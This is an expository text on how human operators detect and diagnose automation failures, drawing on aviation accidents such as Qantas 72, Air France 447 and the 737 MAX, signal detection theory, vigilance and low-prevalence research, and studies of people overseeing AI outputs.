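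Pilots' own reports give a better idea of what handling a malfunction involves. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023), a study for the FAA by the US transport department's Volpe Center, repeats the 20% figure without measuring it again. It analyses 20 events from a confidential reporting system, each with a malfunction that affected, or could have affected, the crew's control of the aircraft. Crews had trouble diagnosing the fault in about half of them. In one, instruments and warning lights came and went on a Boeing 737 soon after take-off. The handbook did not cover the combination, and the airline's maintenance staff could not explain it either, so the crew returned and landed.

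In nearly all 20 events, the crew could not clear the fault in the air, and most diverted or turned back. They kept the flight safe by landing before the fault could get worse, often without knowing its cause. Diverting is the nearest thing an aircraft has to a stop button. The crews found it hard to judge when to give up on the diagnosis and divert. These reports favour success because pilots write them from memory and only those who survive can report. Chandra and colleagues also describe an older review of 107 such reports on emergencies and other abnormal events, which found that crews had handled only about a quarter of the events well.

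### The counting problem

Pilots prevent accidents, but there is little or no data on how many, and the airline safety reports that might help are not public, according to *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a NASA report by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues. The same paper says that the flight crew is listed as a cause in more than 60% of fatal accidents to large airliners. That figure doesn't show that removing pilots would remove most of the accidents, because it leaves out the ones pilots prevent.

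Two invented fleets, each flying the same number of flights, show why the missing figure matters:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents that began with a crew error | 6 | 6 |
| Accidents from failures that the crew could not stop | 4 | 4 |
| **Share of accidents due to human error** | **60%** | **60%** |
| Failures that the crew stopped before they became accidents | 200 | 2 |
| **Accidents with nobody aboard to make errors or stop failures** | **204** | **6** |

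The two fleets have identical accident records. In Fleet A, the crews prevent 200 accidents and cause six, so the fleet would be far less safe without them. In Fleet B they prevent only two and cause six, so removing them would make the fleet safer. The 60% figure is consistent with both cases. Telling them apart would require counting the rescues in the fourth row, which means judging what would have happened if the crew had done nothing.

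Real accidents are harder to sort than the table suggests. Investigators often blame human error when a crew misread a failure it did not start, as at Three Mile Island. Such a case is an unsuccessful rescue and belongs in the second row. Also, an airline that removed its pilots would install more automation in their place, which would stop some of the 200 failures and introduce faults of its own.

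Sarter and colleagues examined 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome. These cases show what skilled crews can do but not how often they do it, because the researchers selected accidents that ended better than they might have. The researchers also compared five accidents in which both engines stopped, and found that the outcomes varied widely, partly because of what the crews did.

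### An experiment with fewer pilots

NASA and the FAA tried to measure the pilots' contribution directly by comparing full crews with reduced ones. Kramer and colleagues recruited 36 pilots from five airlines, paired them into 18 crews, and had them fly from Denver to Albuquerque in a full-motion Boeing 737-800 simulator. Some flights had the normal two pilots. On others, one pilot was resting when the failure began, unable to see or hear the cockpit. The rest had only one pilot. The experiment included six kinds of failure. The report covers one, a large leak in one of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, which each type of crew faced six times.

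Two-pilot crews took an average of 0.9 minutes to start the correct checklist, compared with 2.9 and 3.4 minutes for the other two arrangements. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). Much of the delay for crews with a resting pilot came from the experiment itself, because the researchers made that pilot wait two minutes before returning. The lone pilots were slower because the leak had disconnected the autopilot, so they had to fly by hand while looking for the checklist. Once they started it, they did not take significantly longer to finish.

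All 18 flights landed safely, but two of the lone pilots lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One selected the wrong autopilot mode while setting up a holding pattern, and the aircraft dropped almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed. The other was busy with checklists when the aircraft began an unexpected descent. It had lost 12,000 feet over almost ten minutes by the time he switched on the second autopilot. Air traffic control had already cleared him to descend, so the descent did no harm.

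The other failures in the study included a fuel leak, unreliable airspeed readings and a rudder control that moved by itself. Werfelman (2018), in *Cutting Back?*, reports that lone pilots had a significantly higher workload during these failures, and that pilots dropped tasks and made mistakes when the workload became too great. Even so, every flight landed safely. The pilots rated single-pilot flying unacceptable even when nothing went wrong, though they had a personal stake in whether airlines keep two pilots.

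These results fit Woods's argument about spare capacity. A second pilot made little difference to whether the aircraft landed, but gave the crew more spare capacity to cope if something else had failed. The experiment did not measure how much the first pilot contributes, because every flight had at least one pilot. The aircraft's design had also dealt with the most dangerous consequence of the leak, since either of the 737's two main hydraulic systems can move all the flight controls. Cook's first line of defence had therefore partly contained the failure that the pilots were managing.

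### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the automation itself was at fault in an incident on an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet, in clear weather, with 315 people aboard. Three identical units supplied the plane's flight computers with data such as airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the computers can push the nose down to prevent a stall. *In-flight upset* (2011), the investigation report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes how a false reading got through.

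The computers continually compared the angle-of-attack readings from all three units. If the reading from the first or second unit differed sharply from the others, the software used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked very well against a single false reading, but not against several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. At 12:40 p.m. local time, one unit began sending spikes in all its data, without marking its angle-of-attack readings as invalid.

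The autopilot disconnected two seconds later, and the captain began flying by hand. His first officer had just left the cockpit, so a more junior second officer was in the right-hand seat. Chandra and colleagues reconstruct the next two minutes from the flight recorder and the crew's accounts. At least 22 warning chimes and ten stall warnings sounded, while other alarms indicated that the aircraft was flying too fast. Fault messages scrolled up the screen faster than the second officer could deal with them. The captain noticed that the speed and altitude were jumping about on his own display but steady on the first officer's display and the standby instruments. He could also see the horizon. He concluded that the alarms were false and flew by the instruments he still trusted.

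Two minutes after the first spikes, the computers pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his control stick, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. By then the dive had thrown almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. The dive injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain levelled it. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and he recovered from it too.

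He flew by hand for the rest of the flight, with the automatic thrust off as well. The crew switched off one of the flight computers at the suggestion of the airline's maintenance staff, but the alarms continued. They never found the cause. Since another dive might come at any moment, they headed for the nearest suitable airport, at Learmonth in Western Australia, and descended cautiously. They tested the controls while still above 10,000 feet. The aircraft landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

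The crew completed only part of the chain of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting. They understood which instruments were giving false readings but not why the aircraft had dived. This was enough for them to fly it safely, but not to prevent the injuries. The ATSB called their response timely and appropriate, but it also judged that the software flaw was very unlikely to have caused a worse outcome. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. It would therefore be too strong to say that the pilots saved 315 lives, although they had to land a damaged system amid alarms they could not silence.

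An earlier event involving the same unit on the same aircraft received much less attention. In September 2006, the unit had produced a similar flood of warnings. That crew spotted a faint, flickering fault light on the overhead panel and switched off part of the unit. The warnings stopped, and the flight continued normally. Engineers later tested the unit and found nothing wrong, so it was still on the aircraft two years later. The 2006 crew may well have prevented a dive, but accident statistics don't record rescues of this kind. The event also shows a drawback of relying on operators, because the crew dealt with the problem so smoothly that nobody discovered the flaw in the flight computers.

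### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a critic of both Perrow and the high reliability researchers, believes that resilience engineering puts too much weight on operators and too little on design. An operator who has to improvise is often making up for a hazard that a designer could have removed. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that Hollnagel's Safety-I, in which engineers simply wait for accidents and blame the operator, is a caricature, because engineers in aerospace and defence have long looked for hazards before anyone is hurt. She wants engineers to identify the states that could lead to a serious loss, then design the whole system, including its management and its operators' tools, to stay out of those states.

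Events after Flight 72 support her argument. Airbus first issued a procedure for crews to follow if the same fault recurred. The fault recurred that December on another Qantas A330, and the procedure dealt with only part of the problem. Airbus revised the procedure, then rewrote the software so that such spikes could no longer cause a dive, even if a pilot failed to notice a faint light.

Design also affects how well operators respond. Chandra and colleagues describe a study of 476 accidents between 1990 and 2000, in which crews responded inappropriately to a system failure in 25% of cases on the oldest aircraft and 4% on the newest. The study treated the manufacturer's instructions as correct even when the airline had told its pilots to do something else, so the exact percentages are debatable. But the gap is large, and pilots are unlikely to have changed enough between generations of aircraft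 to explain it.

Leveson's argument also shows a weakness in studying what goes right. Pilots who continue an unstable approach nearly always land safely, so a researcher who counted successes might conclude that they were adapting skilfully, when they might equally be getting used to a risk that will eventually cause an accident. The outcome, good or bad, doesn't show whether the decision to continue was sound, so researchers still need to analyse the hazard to know which habits to encourage.

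Resilience engineers can reply that designers do not foresee everything. In the early 1990s, Airbus put the A330's flight control system through peer reviews, a formal safety assessment, tests and simulations, but none of them revealed the flaw. The flaw caused a dive only once in more than 28 million flight hours. Some faults will remain for operators to deal with, however good the analysis. Cook, like Perrow, warns that a safeguard added after one accident can help cause another. The ATSB considered such a trade-off for a control that would let pilots silence the flood of fault messages. The control would have reduced the distraction on Flight 72, but it might have hidden an important message on another flight.

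The two positions overlap. Hollnagel offered Safety-II as an addition to the older approach, and Leveson wants designers to leave operators room to respond to the unexpected. They differ over where an organisation should look first to improve safety. Leveson's argument is stronger when engineers already know about a hazard and can remove it at a reasonable cost. Operators are often the only remaining defence against hazards nobody has found, but they can use their skill only if the design gives them time, trustworthy information and working controls.

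The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 shows what can happen when operators lack training and procedures for a fault. As on Qantas Flight 72, false angle-of-attack data led the airliner's software to push the nose down. The Qantas captain had 37,000 feet of height, two sets of instruments that still worked, and controls that responded again within two seconds. The Lion Air pilots met the fault just after take-off, in a Boeing 737 MAX whose software pushed the nose down repeatedly. Nobody had trained them on that software or given them a procedure for false angle-of-attack data. They struggled to keep the nose up for most of the 11-minute flight, which ended in a crash that killed everyone on board.

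## Noticing that something is wrong

Pilots can easily notice an aircraft's nose repeatedly dropping, but many automation failures are much less obvious. When a diagnostic program labels a diseased heart as healthy, its screen looks the same as when it is right, and no alarm sounds. The operator has to find the error by checking outputs that are nearly always correct.

### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

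Psychologists analyse this kind of checking with signal detection theory. It separates how well people can tell a faulty output from a sound one from how readily they report a fault. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who oversee AI and have to catch inaccurate or unfair outputs. Each check has one of four results:

| | Operator raises an alarm | Operator lets the output pass |
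|---|---|---|
| Output is faulty | Hit | Miss |
| Output is sound | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, *H*, is the share of faulty outputs that the operator flags. The false alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound outputs that the operator flags.

The theory assumes that every output gives the operator some impression of how suspicious it looks. Faulty outputs tend to look more suspicious than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. The operator raises an alarm whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d prime"), is the distance between the average faulty output and the average sound one. The decision criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold:

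$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher *d′* means the operator is better at telling the two kinds of output apart. If *c* is zero, the operator has no bias either way, and if it is positive, they tend to let outputs pass.

An operator who catches 80% of faulty outputs and raises false alarms on 5% of sound ones has a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 2.49 and a criterion (*c*) of 0.40. If they became suspicious enough to lower *c* to zero, they would catch 89% of the faults but raise false alarms on 11% of the sound outputs. Clearer displays or better training may raise *d′*, but moving the criterion only trades one kind of error for the other. Engineers face the same trade-off when they set a machine's alarms. Uber accepted slower emergency braking in its test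 cars to reduce false alarms.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose that 1 output in 1,000 is faulty and that this operator checks 100,000 of them. They catch 80 of the 100 faulty outputs. They also raise false alarms on 5% of the 99,900 sound ones, which makes 4,995. The chance that any given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.001 \times 0.80}{0.001 \times 0.80 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.016$$

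Only about 1.6% of the alarms are real, so whoever investigates them will find about 62 sound outputs for every faulty one. Problems can be similarly rare in real screening. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it. If faults were that common here, about 5% of this operator's alarms would be real.

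People soon stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect of automation "disuse" and name false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering that when the danger is rare, most alarms may be false. The same is true of alarms that people raise themselves. Each false one takes up colleagues' time and may make the operator look foolish, so the operator has good reason to wait for stronger evidence next time.

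The theory also gives the criterion that would produce the fewest errors. If *p* is the share of faulty outputs, and the operator treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, the best criterion is

$$c = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)}{d'} = \frac{\ln 999}{2.49} \approx 2.78$$

The table compares three ways of handling the same 100,000 outputs:

| | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Total errors |
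|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original criterion (*c* = 0.40) | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 5,015 |
| Criterion with fewest errors (*c* = 2.78) | 6 | 94 | 3 | 97 |
| Never raising an alarm | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An operator who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore miss 94% of the faults and do only slightly better than someone who has stopped checking. The original criterion makes sense only if a miss is about 370 times as bad as a false alarm. In many dangerous systems, a miss is at least that bad. But an organisation that wants its operators to use that criterion has to accept thousands of false alarms without blaming the people who raise them.

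### Long watches

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching goes back to experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth in the 1940s, requested by the Royal Air Force because it was concerned about its radar operators. Participants watched a pointer move round a plain dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes, then declined more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare signals as a person keeps watching is called the vigilance decrement. A phone call in the middle of a session could restore performance, which suggests that the problem was not simply tired eyes.

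Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse in attention was enough to miss one. A brief lapse is also enough to miss a pedestrian crossing in front of a car. A person checking a scan or a written report can take as long as they like, and the fault will still be there when their attention returns. Long watches should do less harm to this kind of work, but rare faults are still easy to miss.

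### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that it also occurs in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers looking for hazards.

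In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets using millions of searches from a mobile game about airport security. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had the least practice at recognising the rarest items, so expectation may not explain the entire gap. The result is still worrying for oversight, because a system can fail in many ways and each kind of failure is rarer than failure in general. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of breast screening, in which about 0.5% of cases involve cancer but fewer than 0.05% show one particular warning sign, distorted tissue structure.

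People might miss rare targets because they see less well or because they demand more evidence. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became more reluctant to report them, as one would expect from the arithmetic of rare failures. Their criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there". Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other objects, did not change significantly. Professionals showed no reliable difference from novices.

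The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified. Some misses in the laboratory are also hasty key presses, which people catch if they can correct their last answer.

Feedback made the shift larger. Searchers who were told after every image whether they were right mostly heard that they were right to report nothing. Many operators get no such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the effect in the workplace. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification experiments in which people without feedback did the opposite, counting more borderline cases as targets when clear ones became rare. Someone who reviews AI outputs for unfairness, which has no sharp boundary, might therefore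 become stricter as the system improves.

Mind wandering may also cause misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of searches, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to inattention. Inattention can look like a change of criterion, because someone who isn't looking raises fewer alarms, whether correct or false. But it should also reduce measured sensitivity. If the operator in the example above passed half of the outputs without looking, their *c* would rise from 0.40 to 1.11 and their *d′* would fall from 2.49 to 1.71. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall of this kind across studies, though their margin of error doesn't rule out a small one.

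### Complacency about a steady machine

Operators also form expectations of a machine from its record. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulator with three tasks. The participants steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges for faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the software detected one, a red light came on and the software corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

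For one group, the software's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half the group and 9 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, the group whose software varied in reliability caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after 40 minutes, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. The journal article that followed, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman,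 Molloy and Singh, 1993), reported two experiments with 40 people in all and put the start of the difference at about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught the failures very efficiently, regardless of the software's record.

People checked less when the software's record was steady. The researchers explained this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each repetition of the same experience strengthens that view. A changing record gives people reasons to revise it. To the researchers' surprise, the average level of reliability made no significant difference within the range tested. People with software that missed seven faults in every block did no better at catching them than people with software that missed two.

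A very dependable machine nearly always has a steady record. If it fails once in 1,000 outputs, its operator will typically see hundreds of sound outputs in a row and may forget the last failure long before the next. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents, suggests that this forgetting can happen very quickly. Some tasks contained a silent defect, meaning a fault with no outward sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when they had just seen the agent fail visibly, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, and seeing the outcome of the previous round did not correct their confidence.

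Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

Operators have other work to do, and it can be sensible to spend less time checking a good machine. A check is worth making if

$$p \times h \times L > k$$

where *p* is the chance that the output is faulty, *h* is the chance that the check reveals the fault, *L* is the loss if nobody does, and *k* is the cost of the check. Suppose that a check takes one minute and catches 80% of faults, and that an unnoticed fault costs five hours of work. If one output in eight is faulty, each check saves 30 minutes on average. If one in 1,000 is faulty, it saves about 14 seconds, and the operator should spend the minute on something else. The answer changes again if a fault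 could kill someone, because *L* is then so large that even a very rare fault justifies the check.

Complacency, then, is a mistake only when operators check less than the risk justifies. Parasuraman and his co-authors had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, so participants were following instructions when they neglected the gauges to some extent. But two results suggest that they checked too little. By the formula, participants with the less reliable software should have watched it more closely, but they caught no larger a share of its failures. And the constant-reliability group did not steer or manage fuel significantly better than the varying-reliability group, so it gained nothing measurable from watching the gauges less.

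Part of the explanation may be that operators judge a machine by the failures they notice. In the experiment, a fault that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds. If the software missed seven of 16 faults in each block, a participant who noticed one in five of its failures would see only one or two of them, and software that was 56% reliable would seem about 91% reliable. Operators who check too little therefore miss the evidence that they should check more. An employer with records of every failure can judge how much checking is worthwhile much better than an operator relying on impressions.

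### The heart-sound experiment

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice a medical AI getting worse. Their randomised study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The 48 participants listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had scripted its answers to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the on-screen images of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

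Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since half of the recordings in each block were normal, guessing would have scored about 50%. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants fell short of the first standard, scoring 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than participants had done before seeing its advice.

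Part of the difficulty is that a physician can see when they disagree with the AI but not when the AI is wrong. A physician who is right 80% of the time unaided, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with a 96% accurate AI on about two recordings in ten and be wrong in 86% of those cases. If the AI's accuracy dropped to 60%, they would disagree on about four in ten, and the physician would be wrong in only 27% of those cases. But a physician who still believed the AI was 96% accurate would keep blaming themselves. By the last block the two would disagree on eight recordings in ten, which should raise suspicion, yet most participants reported no change.

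Half of the participants, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. The researchers expected this to help because it makes people examine the evidence for themselves. Overall it made no difference to accuracy, and in the last block this group scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because scores varied widely within each group of 24 and the gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error. But the study does not support the idea that answering first makes physicians better at catching a failing AI.

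In the group that judged first, the accuracy of participants' answers before seeing the advice stayed stable across the four blocks, but their confidence in those answers fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. They seem to have sensed that something was wrong and blamed their own judgement. Some then followed wrong advice that they could have rejected. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy encouraged this self-doubt, though they did not test other figures.

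The "physicians" included 18 final-year medical students, 19 physicians still in training and 11 experienced physicians, but experience did not affect the results. They worked in a quiet room with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI always got worse in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. Tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the decline, though, because unaided accuracy stayed stable. In the last block, the researchers both changed the AI's accuracy and mismatched the images, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered more.

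A real malfunction could be easier or harder to notice than this one. A physician who used the same system for months would see far more than 40 cases, but might also be busier. The AI might also fail slowly or only for certain patients, and few malfunctions would be as obvious as an AI that is wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to notice such changes because they can compare results across many patients and physicians. One physician might attribute a rise in disagreements to a bad day, but the rise would be much harder to dismiss if it appeared across a whole hospital.

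## Understanding what the system is doing

Some physicians in the heart-sound experiment seem to have noticed a problem but misunderstood it. This is common in more complicated systems, where one fault can set off dozens of alarms and change how the automation behaves.

### Situation awareness

Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies pilots and other operators, divides situation awareness into three levels. At level 1 an operator perceives what is happening, at level 2 they understand what it means, and at level 3 they anticipate what comes next. A pilot who sees the airspeed falling has reached level 1. They reach level 2 when they realise the wing is close to stalling, and level 3 when they expect the aircraft to drop unless they lower the nose. Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking participants what was happening.

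An operator who has only been watching a task often finds it hard to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants made car-navigation decisions with varying help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Some made every decision themselves, some shared the work with the program, and some left it all to the program. The program then failed, and all the participants had to decide without it.

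People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. The problem was worse after full automation than after partial automation. Participants who had relied on the program still perceived the basic information about as well as those who had worked by hand, but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely caused by a shift from active to passive processing, since people who only receive a decision have less reason to work out what the information means. The extra decision time they measured matters most when operators have little time to act.

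A later experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), examined which parts of a task a machine should do. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but when it failed, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described an "automation conundrum", in which operators' situation awareness falls as a system becomes more reliable, making them less likely to be able to take over when needed. This loss of understanding is in addition to the loss of practice that Bainbridge described.

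### Modes and automation surprises

Many automated systems have several modes that respond differently to the same input. Mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 hit a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 people. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists a possible mode error as the cause. The pilots may have wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but entered the number while the autopilot was in a mode where it meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent is about 900 feet per minute.

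Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings described the wider problem in *Automation Surprises* (1997). An automation surprise happens when the machine acts on a rule or state that the operator does not know is active. The operator may have activated it with a mistaken entry, as perhaps happened at Strasbourg. The system may also change mode by itself, for example when an aircraft reaches a chosen altitude or a sensor fails. Uber's one-second suppression of braking was one such hidden state.

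These surprises are hard to diagnose because the machine may be working as its designers intended, so it has no fault to report. The operator has to notice which mode is active, usually from a small label, and remember what that mode does. Most surprises are only a nuisance, since pilots can usually switch to a simpler mode or fly by hand. They become dangerous when the operator has little time or when other instruments also give false information.

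### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The French investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives this sequence:

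| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and automation | What the crew saw or heard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect; flight controls switch to a backup mode without the usual stall protection | Two brief stall warnings; displayed speed soon falls from about 275 to 60 knots |
| 11 | Aircraft starts to climb as the pilot flying pulls the nose up | The other pilot says they have lost the speeds |
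| 31 | Speed on the left display becomes valid again | 223 knots on the left; standby instrument still wrong |
| 46 | Aircraft approaches a stall | Stall warning sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
| About 100 | Aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | Captain returns; stall warning stops |
| About 130 | Pilot flying lowers the nose | Stall warning starts again |
| 263 | Aircraft hits the sea | Ground warnings in the last seconds |

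The aircraft was sound when the autopilot disconnected. The pilots could have flown safely by keeping its attitude and thrust close to their normal cruise values until all three displayed speeds agreed again, about a minute after the disconnection.

The pilots needed to infer that the failures all came from bad airspeed readings and that the procedure for unreliable airspeed applied. They recognised within seconds that the speeds were wrong, but they never connected this with the procedure. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed and had rejected them, but the central display showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, in messages that quickly replaced one another. Both co-pilots had practised the failure in the simulator, but in a version that they expected and that could occur without any warnings.

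Mode confusion probably made the problem worse. The flight directors are green bars on the main display that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then came back by themselves in a different mode and indicated that the nose should go up. The only sign of the new mode was a label at the top of the display. According to the BEA, the pilot flying may have followed the bars, believing they would hold the cruising altitude. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires pilots to switch the flight directors off for this reason.

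When the long stall warning began, the crew had to infer that it was genuine and that the aircraft was too slow, but several signs seemed to contradict it. The rushing air and the shaking could have suggested excessive speed, and an arrow on the display showed the aircraft accelerating. The two short warnings at the start may have made the system seem unreliable. The pilot may also have believed that an A330 could not stall, which is nearly true when its normal protections are working.

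The warning then became misleading. It switched off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid below that speed. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. Someone who used the warning to judge their actions would therefore have wrongly concluded that they should raise the nose. The BEA thought it was probably too late to recover by then, so this flaw may not have changed the outcome.

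The BEA had to infer the pilots' beliefs from recordings, so its explanations of why one of them kept pulling back are plausible reconstructions. It has firmer evidence that their distrust of the stall warning was not unusual. In earlier incidents, other crews who lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude also heard stall warnings and tended to dismiss them. Those crews came to no harm because they had stayed close to normal flight.

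### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. MCAS moved the horizontal tail, or stabilizer, to push the nose down when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. A high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to trigger it. Pilots could stop it with the switches they used to adjust the stabilizer, but it would act again after five seconds if the reading was still high.

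On Lion Air Flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees too high. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that this error set off a stall warning, which shook the captain's control column as the aircraft left the ground, and made his airspeed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. When the crew retracted the flaps, the error also caused MCAS to push the nose down for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. After they briefly extended the flaps and retracted them, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

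The crew had to infer that the stabilizer's movement was the most urgent of these problems and that they should treat it as a "runaway stabilizer", a known failure with its own procedure. That procedure included using two switches to cut power to the motor that MCAS was using. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a runaway by its continuous nose-down movement. But MCAS moved the stabilizer in bursts and stopped whenever the pilots corrected it, so it looked different from the failure they had studied.

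Another crew had reached the right conclusion on the same aircraft's previous flight. They corrected several nose-down movements before they noticed that the stabilizer was moving by itself. The captain switched off the stabilizer motor, switched it on again to see what would happen, and switched it off for good when the problem returned. The crew also worked through the checklists for unreliable airspeed and conflicting altitude readings, and landed safely. Pilots could therefore solve the problem without knowing about MCAS, though not at once.

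After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots to use the cutoff switches if the stabilizer wrongly pushed the nose down. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 faced the same fault, discussed the switches and apparently used them. By then the stabilizer had already moved too far, and they had to keep pulling hard on the controls to stay level. Recorded data suggest that someone turned the stabilizer motor back on about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The crew had largely understood the problem, but too late for the standard response to restore normal control.

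Boeing's safety assessment assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) put the assumed reaction time at four seconds and reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. On the Ethiopian flight, the first nose-down movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds after it ended. He therefore took about 12 seconds to respond, three times as long as Boeing had assumed, though he may well have pulled on the control column before that.

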